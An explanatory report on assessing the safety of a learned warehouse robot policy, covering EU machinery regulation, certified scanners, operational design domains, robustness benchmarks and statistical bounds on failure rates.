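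It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a policy that stops learning before delivery. The Regulation's preamble exempts software that can't learn or evolve and that programmers wrote only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen policy no longer learns, but nobody programmed its behaviour line by line. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that such models count because they evolved during training and the results show up in operation. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* likewise reads the wording as covering AI-based machine-safety systems. Intertek has a commercial interest in more testing, but its reading fits the stated worry about opacity, which remains after learning stops, so suppliers would be prudent to plan for that reading.

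In July 2026, the EU changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), most of the Act's high-risk requirements will reach machinery through additions to the Machinery Regulation. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe, notes that the effect will depend on what the additions contain.

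The depot robot's policy may fall outside the high-risk rules. AI used only for non-safety automation doesn't count as a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger people does, so a policy controlling a robot that lifts heavy cartons near staff could qualify. However, the machine must also belong to a category listed for third-party assessment, according to a UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). A parcel robot that detects people with a conventional scanner probably doesn't. The UK government expects few machines to meet both conditions at present. Great Britain is keeping its own 2008 machinery rules for now, and the government plans to update them in line with the EU's Machinery Regulation.

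If someone modifies a machine after purchase in a way the manufacturer didn't plan, and the change creates or increases a risk that needs significant new protective measures, that person must assess the machine again. Raising the robot's speed by a third could require a new assessment if it needs new safeguards. Moving the racking probably wouldn't, because it doesn't change the robot itself, even though it changes the danger at the corner.

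### Certified scanners underneath a learned policy

Many safety engineers want the learned policy to have no part in protecting people, a position Michael Bearman takes in *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026). In the usual design, the policy chooses what the robot does, and a separate certified layer of scanners, speed limits and emergency stops can always halt it.

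A laser scanner has several advantages over a learned safety function. It measures distance and doesn't have to recognise what it has detected, so a person in an unusual costume triggers a stop just as a cardboard box would. Engineers can design it so that a broken component also causes a stop, as the Machinery Regulation requires of protective devices. The evidence that the scanner is safe also remains valid when the supplier retrains the robot's policy. With a learned safety function, engineers would have to check after every update whether the old tests still apply.

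Suppose that in June the policy drives towards a person once in 10,000 trips, and the scanner fails to prevent the collision in one of every 1,000 such cases. That makes one collision in 10 million trips. If the policy's errors become ten times as frequent in December, the rate rises to one in a million. But if the scanner also fails in one case out of 50, because wet floors lengthen the braking distance and long cartons stick out above its beam, there is one collision in 50,000 trips, 200 times the June rate. The scanner's certificate doesn't protect against this. It assumes that someone has set the scanner's zones for the actual speed, load and floor, so the scanner needs its own operational design domain (ODD).

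The main argument against relying only on scanners is that they can't tell a person from a parked cage. A robot that stops for every object within 4 m would hardly move in a crowded aisle, and staff who need the parcels will be tempted to shrink the zone or switch it off. A learned detector that can tell the difference could let the robot keep working, and EU law allows such a detector if it passes third-party assessment. A cautious compromise is to let the detector slow or stop the robot earlier, but never cancel a stop triggered by the scanner. This adds some protection around people but doesn't make the robot any faster among cages.

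### What the scanners leave out

A 15 kg carton that slips from 1.5 m reaches the floor in 0.55 seconds, and stopping the robot's wheels does not prevent the fall. The Machinery Regulation requires that nothing a machine holds may fall, but where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective fully, the design must come as close as possible. The defect rates of Amazon's shelf-stowing robots suggest that manufacturers are still some way from preventing all drops.

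The depot can use its certified equipment to make a drop less harmful. For example, the robot could lift a carton above knee height only while the scanner detects nobody within a metre and a half, and leave anything over 10 kg to staff. These limits belong in the operational design domain (ODD) alongside the limits on clutter and speed. They reduce the harm whether a carton falls because of a bad grasp, a torn box or unfamiliar wrapping.

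Picking the wrong item can also cause harm, and a scanner that detects people won't detect the mistake. A robot that puts a parcel of lithium batteries on the line for air freight creates a fire risk on an aircraft, even if it moves smoothly and touches nobody. The Machinery Regulation defines risk in terms of injury or damage to health, so most wrong deliveries fall outside it. A barcode reader at the conveyor would catch many of them, provided the line stops when the code is missing or unexpected.

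Other harm appears later or somewhere else. The robot may crush a bottle of cleaning fluid inside an intact box, or hit a rack's upright post hard enough to weaken it without moving it. The scanner will also miss a person's arm reaching into the cage above its beam. The depot needs another limit or check for each of these, such as a force limit on the robot's arm, an inspection after any hard contact, or a rule that nobody reaches into a cage while the robot is working there.

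### Can the list ever be complete?

Hawkins says that no published list of driving conditions comes with a guarantee that it is complete, including one that draws on more than 50 sources. Far less work has gone into listing the conditions in warehouses. If the operational design domain (ODD) omits an important factor, developers may never test for it, and the robot can fail even when every listed condition is within its limits.

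A defender of operational design domains (ODDs) can reply that the list only has to make departures detectable, so that the robot stops before they cause problems. With a restrictive ODD, tight limits and software that watches for unusual conditions, it doesn't have to name everything that might go wrong.

The reply works well for factors that the depot measures. The depth camera counts neighbouring parcels, so nobody has to predict why a cage might be overfull. The reply also works for some factors that nobody listed. Suppose a new brand of slippery tape makes cartons harder to grip, and the missed-grasp rate rises from 2% to 6% over a morning. The operational design domain (ODD) doesn't mention tape, but a limit on the missed-grasp rate would stop the robot. A limit on results can therefore catch causes missing from the list, as long as they produce frequent minor failures before a serious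 one.

An operational design domain (ODD) works less well for factors that nobody measures. A restrictive ODD forbids any condition it doesn't list, but a robot can't apply that rule to a condition it can't detect. For example, a carton whose base has softened in the rain looks normal, weighs about the right amount and may be the only one that day, so the first sign of trouble is the bottom falling out.

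Adding more checks also causes more false alarms. If each of 20 checks wrongly stops one job in 1,000, about 2% of jobs stop unnecessarily. At 300 jobs a day, that is about six false alarms, and staff may start to clear alarms without looking. The depot should therefore keep the checks that have prevented harm or would catch severe harm, and review the others.

A list of operating conditions can't cover everything, and how much this matters depends on the harm the robot can do when it fails. A robot handling a cage of light parcels behind a barrier might break a few items when it meets an unlisted condition, but one lifting 15 kg cartons beside a walkway could permanently injure someone, and no detector is certain to react in time. In the second case, the depot has to limit the carton weight, the lift height and who can stand underneath, even if the robot has never dropped a carton.

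## How do testers find the conditions in which a robot fails?

Most testers change one condition at a time and record how far the success rate falls. This finds a policy's main weaknesses with relatively few tests, but it can miss failures that appear only when several conditions change together. Newer methods use earlier results to choose each new test, then fit a formula that estimates the chance of failure in untested conditions. Simulated tests are fairly good for ranking conditions by difficulty but poor for predicting how often a real robot will fail.

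Testers can't try every combination of conditions. If the depot's ODD lists eight factors and the supplier picks five levels of each, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. At a minute per rollout, trying each combination once would take 271 days of non-stop testing, and a single attempt is weak evidence about a failure rate.

### Changing one factor at a time

Changing one factor at a time takes only 33 conditions, the ordinary one plus four other levels of each of the eight factors. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies this way on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks. The table shows three of the policies.

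| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| Camera position | 15.8% | 59.7% | 4.3% |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 50.3% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 34.3% |
| Reworded instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 71.8% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 25.3% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 59.1% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 80.0% |

The original scores of π0 and UniVLA differ by only three points, but π0 does worst when the arm starts in a new pose, and UniVLA does worst when the camera moves.

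A policy can also score well for the wrong reason. Rewording the instruction barely reduced OpenVLA-OFT's performance, so Fei and colleagues checked whether the policy used the instruction at all. On one group of tasks, it did about as well with a blank instruction. When they asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the policy had learned to pick up the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the policies tended to carry out the original task. A depot that tested only rewordings of "empty the cage" would get a reassuring result from a policy that ignores its instructions. The test also needs requests that call for a different action, such as taking the soft sacks first.

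Testing one change at a time can also miss failures that appear only when changes combine. Poor lighting lowered several policies' success rates by only about ten points, and Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames to find out why. With only the fixed camera blacked out, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts because they also had a wrist camera, but success fell to nearly zero when both were blacked out. In the depot, a failing lamp or a smear on the wrist camera might do little harm alone, but together they could leave the policy without a usable image.

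Fei and colleagues measured combinations directly by running OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each pairing of six changes. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time normally, 60% in dim light and 60% with a shifted camera. Each change alone leaves two thirds of the successes, so if the changes acted independently, both together would leave two thirds of 60%, or 40%. In the tests, OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse under pairs of changes than this kind of calculation predicts.

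In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that the combined loss on a real arm was roughly the sum of the separate losses. In the example, two losses of 30 points would lower the success rate from 90% to 30%. The two findings are compatible, because adding the losses always gives a lower success rate than multiplying the shares that remain.

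If the losses from individual factors add when the factors are combined, a tester can estimate many combinations from the 33 single-factor conditions. Checking this takes only 28 more conditions, one for each pair of the eight factors, with both factors at their worst levels. Any pair whose loss is much larger than the sum of its two single-factor losses is worth testing further.

### Why benchmarks disagree about which factors matter

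Colosseum, a 2024 benchmark, automated this kind of testing early on. According to a comparison in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025), it varied lighting, textures, distractors, camera position, object size and hidden properties such as weight. It did not vary the instruction or the positions of the objects, so it couldn't reveal whether a policy had merely memorised where things were.

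Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (unrelated to RoboPRO) that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks except for tiny shifts in object positions. Policies that scored above 90% on LIBERO nearly collapsed when the team moved the objects further or slightly changed the task. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object had moved more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. In one test, the team removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the arm still reached for the spot where the bottle usually stood.

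Gao and colleagues sorted possible changes into 22 kinds, by whether they alter what the robot sees, what it is told or what it has to do. They tested three policies on a real arm in a total of 885 trials. Changes in appearance alone did the least harm, except for changes in camera angle. Changes to the instruction did a lot of harm, although in *LIBERO-Plus* they were among the mildest.

Some of these disagreements come from how researchers group the changes. π0 lost only 24 points under layout changes in *LIBERO-Plus* but nearly all of its score when objects were moved in *LIBERO-PRO*. The layout score in *LIBERO-Plus* averages two kinds of change, extra objects and moved targets. For several policies, including π0, moved targets caused most of the drop.

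Rewording an instruction doesn't hurt a policy's performance if the policy can infer its task from the scene, as the tests with blank instructions showed. Gao and colleagues set all four of their basic tasks at the same sink, which probably made the task harder to infer.

The size of a change also matters, especially compared with the range in the training data. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) changed a table's height by a few centimetres, and one policy's success rate fell from about 65% to 10%. Liao and colleagues changed a table's height by an inch (2.5 cm) and found that table height mattered least of their three factors. Their policy had trained at heights of 1 and 3 inches and was tested at 2, whereas the policy in the other study had apparently trained at one height. Liao and colleagues also warn that their ranking depends on the distances they chose,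 including moving the object by about 6 inches and the camera by about 2.5 feet.

Rankings of failure conditions also go out of date as policies improve. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports 96.2% success on *LIBERO-Plus* when the arm's starting pose changes, compared with about 6% for π0. The new policy succeeded in 87.8% of all tests, though changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the scene remain a problem. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) applies one method to two base models and compares the results with a baseline on 1,506 shared *LIBERO-Plus* tasks. One model gained most when the camera moved, while the other gained most when the arm's starting state changed and hardly at all when the camera moved.

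A robot policy that does well in ordinary conditions can still fail when they change. *XPolicyLab* (2026) includes an August 2026 leaderboard for RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks. The top policy, FastWAM, succeeded 77.8% of the time in clean scenes but 1.9% in randomised ones, the lowest randomised score in the top ten. π0.5 came third in clean scenes with 70.7%, but its 46.0% in randomised scenes was the best by 20 points.

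Results on one group of factors don't predict results on another either. Gao and colleagues found that policies that coped well with one change in appearance tended to cope with others (average correlation 0.84), but the average correlation between kinds of change in different groups was 0.02. The depot can therefore borrow a benchmark's list of factors but not its ranking, and it has to test its own policy over the range of conditions it expects in December.

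### Choosing each test from the results so far

Testers can save trials by using earlier results to choose where to test next, which is called active testing. Liao and colleagues tried it with a real arm and a version of π0 that they had fine-tuned for three tasks: lifting a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, the table height and the camera position, which gave 2,331 combinations of task and conditions within the arm's reach. They ran every combination, at about a minute each, and scored partial progress as well as success. They could then judge methods that use fewer trials against the full results.

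Active testing works as follows:

1. Run the robot in some randomly chosen conditions. Liao and colleagues used 30.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the score in every condition, including untried ones, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Work out which untried condition would improve the model most. The simplest rule picks the one with the most uncertain prediction.
4. Run the robot there, add the result to the data and fit the model again.
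5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out. The study's budget was 100 trials per task.

One of the models, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar conditions give similar scores. The assumed correlation between two conditions is exp(−r²). To compute r², the model divides the difference in each factor by a length scale learned for that factor, squares the results and adds them up. Suppose the length scale for the number of parcels touching the target is 2. Cages that differ by one parcel then have a correlation of 0.78, so a test on one is good evidence about the other. Cages that differ by four parcels have a correlation of 0.02, so tests on the June cages would provide almost no evidence about the December ones.

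The best combination in the study trained four neural networks on the same results and ran trials where their predictions disagreed. If one network confidently predicts success in a dim aisle and another confidently predicts failure, a trial there will help show which is right. If all four predict a 50% chance of success, the outcome may be random, and another trial would add little information.

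Active testing typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100. At a minute per trial, that saves less than an hour, but the method is more useful when trials take longer. If staff need ten minutes to pack a test cage for each trial, it saves three to seven hours.

The evidence has limits, however. Liao and colleagues drew the active-test results from their complete set of trials instead of running the tests live, which assumes that repeating a trial would give the same outcome. They also didn't count the work of moving the table and camera between trials, which could be considerable if a computer picks a very different set-up each time. The study covered only three factors, so it can't show how the method would do with eight.

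Their rules also treat every condition as equally important, which doesn't suit a depot. One rule they tried picks the test that most reduces the average uncertainty over a list of conditions. The depot could weight that list by how often each condition will occur in December and give extra weight to conditions where a failure could hurt someone.

Testers have to repeat some of this work whenever engineers retrain the policy. Liao and colleagues recorded new demonstrations at the points where the robot had failed and retrained the policy. The average score on the cup task rose by 0.61 on a three-point scale, but scores fell in a few conditions.

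### From test results to a failure probability

A risk model is a formula that turns the values of the factors into a probability of failure. The usual starting point is logistic regression, which gives each factor a weight, adds up the weighted values to get a total z, and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the depot's grasp records give z = −4 + 0.5 × (parcels touching the target) + 0.1 × (weight in kg). A 5 kg parcel touching one other then has a 4.7% chance of a failed grasp, and a 15 kg carton touching four others has a 38% chance. If 70% of December's grasps resemble the first case and 30% the second, about 15% will fail. If the depot never tested a target touching four others, the 38% is little more than a guess, because the formula assumes that the trend continues.

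Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, built a model of this kind from simulated pick-and-place tasks. The controller used scripted movements, not a learned policy. In the first stage, Kim ran 10,000 trials on each of two robots, spread evenly over the possible conditions. The trials on one robot, a Franka arm, varied eight factors: friction, weight, off-centre weight, size, error in the arm's joints, number of obstacles, shape and placement.

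In the second stage, Kim split the range of each measured factor into ten bins and identified those where the Franka arm succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. Kim then ran another 10,000 trials in that region, because conditions where the robot nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails provide little information about the boundary between success and failure. The success rate was 33.3% in the first stage and 63.9% in the second. Neither rate predicts performance at a real site, because Kim chose the mix of conditions.

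The final model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.780, which means there is a 78% chance that it gave a randomly chosen failed trial a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Kim credits the second stage with raising the AUC from 0.754, but the final model also had twice as much data. Kim reports 0.754 for 10,000 evenly spread trials and the same figure for 20,000 in a later comparison, so the benefit of the second stage is unclear.

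AUC measures only ranking. A model could rank every condition correctly and still estimate each failure probability at half its true value. Sampling near the 50% boundary also puts few tests in the safest region, although a depot mainly needs to know where the failure rate exceeds 1% or 2%.

Kim also provides a formula for the friction needed to succeed half the time with an object of mass m, in kilograms:

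μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

The formula requires a friction of 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. Kim's text gives 0.62 for the 1 kg object, so anyone using the formula to set an operating limit should redo the calculation. Above about 1.4 kg, the formula requires more friction than the highest value tested. Above 2.6 kg, it gives a meaningless negative number, so it can't be used for the depot's heavier cartons, which weigh up to 15 kg.

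In Kim's model, the number of obstacles had no clear effect on failure, but clutter badly hurt the learned policies in household tests. A script that doesn't have to find its target by sight may well be less sensitive to clutter, which could explain the difference. A risk model applies only to the controller that produced its data, so the depot would have to build one from trials of its own policy.

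### Seven policies, no successes

Kim also ran seven VLAs, including two versions of one model and two sizes of another, on 68 simulated industrial scenarios. None succeeded even once, while the scripted controller succeeded every time. Kim had fine-tuned one of the VLAs, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, on LIBERO tasks, and it succeeded on those 97.65% of the time in a different simulator. Kim concludes that academic benchmarks don't predict whether a policy is ready for industry.

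That may be true, but a fault in the set-up would also produce zeros, and several details suggest there was one. The policies failed all 20 of the ordinary scenarios, which had standard objects, standard lighting or central placement. Kim used the same fixed scale to convert every policy's outputs into movements, and suggests that a scale mismatch may explain why one policy, SmolVLA, collided in 66 of the 68 scenarios. GR00T had learned from a front camera and a wrist camera, but Kim's description of the test mentions only a screen-capture camera.

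The script's perfect score shows only that the tasks are possible. Kim argues that it also rules out a fault in the test system, but a scripted controller doesn't depend on camera images or on the conversion of a policy's outputs, so faults there wouldn't lower its score. *XPolicyLab*, which provides a common interface for 42 policies, warns that camera names, colour channel order and gripper scaling can change unnoticed when engineers connect a policy to a new test.

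Kim could separate the two explanations by recreating a scene from each policy's training data in the new simulator and running the policy there. If a policy still scored zero, that would suggest a problem with the connection or the simulated images rather than hard industrial conditions.

The result also calls for caution because all the tests took place in simulation, and because Kim, the sole author, works for AgentAI, the company behind ROBOGATE, and recommends the tool for checking robots before deployment. The scripted controller scored 100% on the 68 scenarios but only 33.3% on the same type of arm when Kim spread the conditions evenly, so the scenarios were far easier than the full range. The result still gives buyers good reason to ask which simulator produced a supplier's score and to repeat the test in their own conditions.

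### Red teaming with edited images

Red teaming means looking for ways to make a system fail. With a real robot, this can be slow and dangerous, so Majumdar and colleagues looked for weaknesses by editing images. They took pictures from the start of ordinary runs and used an image-editing model to change the lighting, recolour the table, or add a laptop or a person. A second model discarded edits that didn't match the request.

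They then measured how far each edited image lay from ordinary images in the policy's internal representation, and flagged those beyond a threshold. They set the threshold to flag about 35% of ordinary images, matching the policy's failure rate under ordinary conditions. The predicted success rate under a change is the share of edited images that are not flagged. If 90 of 100 images with a raised table are flagged, the predicted success rate is 10%.

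The team checked the predictions in more than 500 real trials covering two policies and 12 changes. The correlation between the predicted and real rankings of the changes was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other. The predicted success rates were wrong by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Each real success rate came from only about 20 trials, so some of that error is noise.

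The predictions also helped improve the policy. The team recorded about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions that looked worst, and success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold after retraining.

The method treats unfamiliar conditions as hard, but Liu and colleagues' tests with slower objects showed that they aren't always. It also can't detect changes that don't show in a picture, such as a carton that now holds wine instead of jumpers.

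### Rehearsals in generated video

A video model can simulate the whole attempt. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's Veo 2 video model to predict what four robot cameras would see after a given movement. The policy uses the predicted images to choose the robot's next movement, the model generates the next images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then judge whether the robot succeeded.

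The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks. The simulator ranked the versions accurately in ordinary conditions. For the best version, it also correctly ranked four changes by difficulty. Small and large distractors did the least harm, a new background did more, and a new object to pick up did the most. The correlation between predicted and real success across these conditions was 0.86, though it is based on only a handful of points.

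The predicted success rates were consistently lower than the real ones. An assessor can therefore use the simulator to decide which changes to test first, but not to estimate the failure rate. Guru and colleagues' physics simulator supports the same use, since it ranked five policies correctly in cluttered scenes.

Generated video is particularly useful for tests that nobody should run on real people. In one simulated scene, a robot told "Quick, grab the red block!" touched a human hand with its gripper as it reached for the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors on it. The team reproduced both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. They don't report how often the simulator predicted danger that didn't occur or missed danger that did, so finding no unsafe behaviour in simulation would not show that a policy is safe.

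The simulator also produces physical errors. Contact with small objects is often unrealistic, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Eight-second videos are long enough to show a single grasp but not a 40-skill job. The depot could use edited photographs or generated video of its own cages to find out which changes in appearance seem risky. It could then save its real trials for heavy cartons, sagging sacks, damp floors and full-length jobs, with dummies in place of people.

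## How can the risk be bounded in numbers?

A few hundred trials without a failure can put an upper bound of about 1% on a robot's failure rate, provided the trials are independent and match the conditions in which the robot will work. If conditions change, the bound holds only under an assumption about the size of the change. That assumption is mild when familiar conditions become more or less common. When the robot meets conditions that no trial covered, the trials give no useful bound, and the depot has to keep the robot out of those conditions or cap the harm it can do in them.

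### What a clean record proves

A robot that succeeds in 20 trials out of 20 could still have a true failure rate of about one in six. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give 83.2% as the lower end of the two-sided 95% interval for the success rate. A robot with that success rate would complete 20 trials without a failure 2.5% of the time, which is the chance of error the interval allows at each end. An assessor who worries only about too many failures can put the whole 5% on that side, which lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from 16.8% to 13.9%.

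This exact binomial limit is the highest failure rate that would still produce a result this good or better at least 5% of the time. After n trials without a failure, it is the q that solves (1 − q)^n = 0.05, which is about 3/n.

| Trials | Limit after 0 failures | Limit after 1 failure | Limit after 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 34.4% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 14.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
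| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.26% |

A limit of 1% is too weak for long jobs. To finish 95% of its 40-skill jobs, the depot robot needs each skill to fail at most 0.13% of the time, and showing that takes about 2,300 trials without a failure. Showing that it collides on at most one trip in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trips without a collision.

Comparisons between policies need many trials too. Gao, Gautam and colleagues calculate that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy. In an example in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), two policies differ by 18 percentage points after 20 trials each, but there is more than a one-in-ten chance that the policy that did worse is actually the better one.

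A supplier who tests ten versions of a policy and reports the lowest limit makes the result look better than it is. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) shows that the probability of that limit holding may be only 0.95^10, or 60%, because the version with the lowest limit may have been lucky. The supplier can restore 95% confidence by calculating each version's limit at 99.5%. With 300 trials and no failures, this raises the limit from 1.0% to 1.7%.

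All these figures assume independent trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) meets this condition in simulation by starting every test run from a freshly drawn state with fresh noise, but trials in a depot tend to share cages, lamps and shifts. Suppose the 300 clean grasps came from 30 cages, ten from each. If grasp success depends mostly on how staff packed the cage, ten grasps from one cage provide little more evidence than one. Counting cages instead of grasps raises the limit from 1.0% to 9.5%.

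The right figure is probably somewhere between the two, but a record without failures can't show whether failures come in clusters. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* applies the same caution to claims about unseen objects, which should be judged by the number of objects the robot tried rather than the number of rollouts. A depot with time for 300 test grasps would learn most by making each one in a differently packed cage.

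### Getting more from fewer real trials

Testers often want to check results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear. This is a mistake with a binomial limit, because a tester who can stop at any time will tend to stop after a lucky streak. Sequential tests account for this kind of stopping.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, offer one for comparing two policies. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the new policy is no better than the old one. The stake starts at 1. After each pair of trials, one per policy, the tester multiplies it by

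1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores, from 0 to 1, and ξ is the size of the bet, also from 0 to 1, which depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the stake tends not to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore stop when it does. With ξ at 0.5, each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the stake by 1.5, so eight such pairs and no losses are enough.

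Snyder and colleagues tried the test on more than 4,500 real and 2,000 simulated rollouts. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that record only success or failure. Much of the reduction comes from giving partial credit. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a performance gap that takes 80 trials to establish with pass-or-fail scoring and 18 with a continuous score. However, a policy can make more progress on average and still drop more cartons, so the depot would need a separate test for drops.

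Simulated trials can also reduce the number of real trials needed, but they are biased. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy succeeded more often in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones, largely because the real plastic bin was much lighter and easier to knock aside.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) correct for this bias with SureSim, a method they present in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. The tester draws a large set of situations, simulates all of them, and runs a random few on the real robot. The estimate is the average simulated score plus the average difference between real and simulated scores in those few situations. If the simulated success rate is 80% and the real robot does 10 points worse than the simulation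 there, the estimate is 70%. The method then puts a confidence interval around this estimate.

The main experiment tested whether a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate could do the same with other objects. With 60 objects tested both on hardware and in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation, the 90% interval was 0.160 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. By the paper's measure of savings, matching the narrower interval without simulation would have taken over 25% more hardware testing. For π0, with more than 2,100 extra simulations, the saving was over 20%.

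For π0, extra simulations stopped helping after about 500, because the correction still came from only 60 pairs of real and simulated scores. The benefit also depends on how well simulation predicts individual real results. The correlation between paired scores was 0.72 for the tomato policy and 0.59 for π0. In another set-up for π0, the correlation was about zero and simulation didn't narrow the interval.

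The guarantee requires the real and simulated situations to come from the same mix. Badithela and colleagues could meet this requirement only roughly, because they used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and took the extra simulated ones from a public library of 3D models. SureSim estimates performance in the mix that the tester sampled, so a depot that samples June's cages gets a better estimate for June.

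### A different mix of known conditions

Suppose the depot robot succeeds in 98% of rollouts in clear cages and 80% in cluttered ones. If 10% of cages are cluttered, its overall success rate is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 80% = 96.2%. If 60% are cluttered in December, the rate falls to 87.2%.

When conditions don't fall into neat groups, an assessor can weight each June trial by the expected frequency of its conditions in December divided by their frequency in June. Here a clear-cage trial gets a weight of 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 and a cluttered-cage trial a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6. One failed grasp in a cluttered cage then moves the estimate as much as 13 or 14 failures in clear cages, so the result can be unreliable even with many June trials.

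Suppose the 98% and 80% success rates come from 500 trials in June's mix, with 9 failures in 450 clear cages and 10 in 50 cluttered ones. The upper binomial limits on the two failure rates are 3.8% and 33.7%, each at 97.5% confidence so that both hold with at least 95% confidence. Weighted for December's mix, they give an upper limit of 22% on the overall failure rate, far above the estimate of 12.8%. If the depot had run 300 of its 500 trials in cluttered cages and seen the same failure rates, the limit would be 17%. An assessor who expects more clutter should therefore run more of the trials in cluttered cages, even if they are rare today.

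Reweighting assumes that a cluttered cage in December is as hard as a cluttered cage in June. If June's cluttered cages had three parcels touching the target and December's have eight, the 80% no longer applies. A fitted risk model like Kim's can estimate rates between tested levels of clutter, but beyond them it extends a trend that may not continue.

### A change of limited size

An assessor who can't describe the change may still be willing to assume that it is small. Total variation distance measures its size as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Failure is an event, so its probability can't rise by more than the distance. *PACT* (2026) uses this property to limit how far a robot policy's behaviour changes in training. At a distance of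 0.1, a failure rate of 2% can rise to at most 12%. That would happen if a tenth of June's jobs, all of them successes, were replaced by new jobs that all failed.

The limit is often much too high. For a list of categories, the distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in their shares, so moving from a 90/10 mix of cages to a 40/60 mix is a distance of 0.5. Under the limit, June's failure rate of 3.8% could therefore rise to as much as 53.8%, but it actually rises to 12.8%.

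A more precise version multiplies the distance by the gap between the highest and lowest possible values. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves it for any bounded quantity. The robot fails in 2% of clear cages and 20% of cluttered ones, so the rise is at most 18 × 0.5 = 9 points, which here equals the actual rise. But to use this version, the assessor must know the failure rate in the worst condition, which is usually what they are trying to find out.

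The distance also has to cover everything that happens during a job, not only how it starts. Suppose a damp floor and new staff change what follows each skill by a distance of up to 0.005. The total can reach 0.06 over 12 skills and 0.20 over 40, so the same change per skill allows a rise in failures over three times as large on December's jobs. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) measures the distance with an expert in control and must add a term, because a learned policy's own actions can take the robot where the expert wouldn't go.

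Some methods use Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far conditions move. It would treat a floor that is always slightly damper than it was in June as a small change, while under total variation that floor can be as different from June's as an ice rink. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) uses Wasserstein distance to certify learned controllers under a bounded shift, but its practical method applies to linear systems whose dynamics don't vary over time, which excludes a gripper that makes and breaks contact with cartons.

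The depot also has to justify its assumed distance of 0.1. A classifier like the one Cai and colleagues use to tell two datasets apart can show that the distance is large. If it correctly identifies the season for 80% of jobs, drawn equally from June and December, the distance is at least 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. If it does no better than guessing, the distance may still be large, because a better classifier might find a difference. Before December there are no December jobs to test, so the depot has to assume that the distance is small and cannot confirm it with June's data.

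### Conditions the robot has never met

If a share u of December's jobs involves conditions that no trial covered, and the robot fails at most a fraction f of the others, its overall failure rate is at most

f + (1 − f)u

*In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) derives the general form of this rule by assuming the worst possible result wherever evidence is missing. With f at 2% and u at 5%, the limit is 6.9%. If 60% of December's cages are more cluttered than any in the trials, u is 60% and the limit rises to 60.8%. If the robot succeeded in all of those cages, the overall failure rate could be as low as 0.8%. Ten times as many June trials would hardly narrow this range, because they would give no information about the untested cages.

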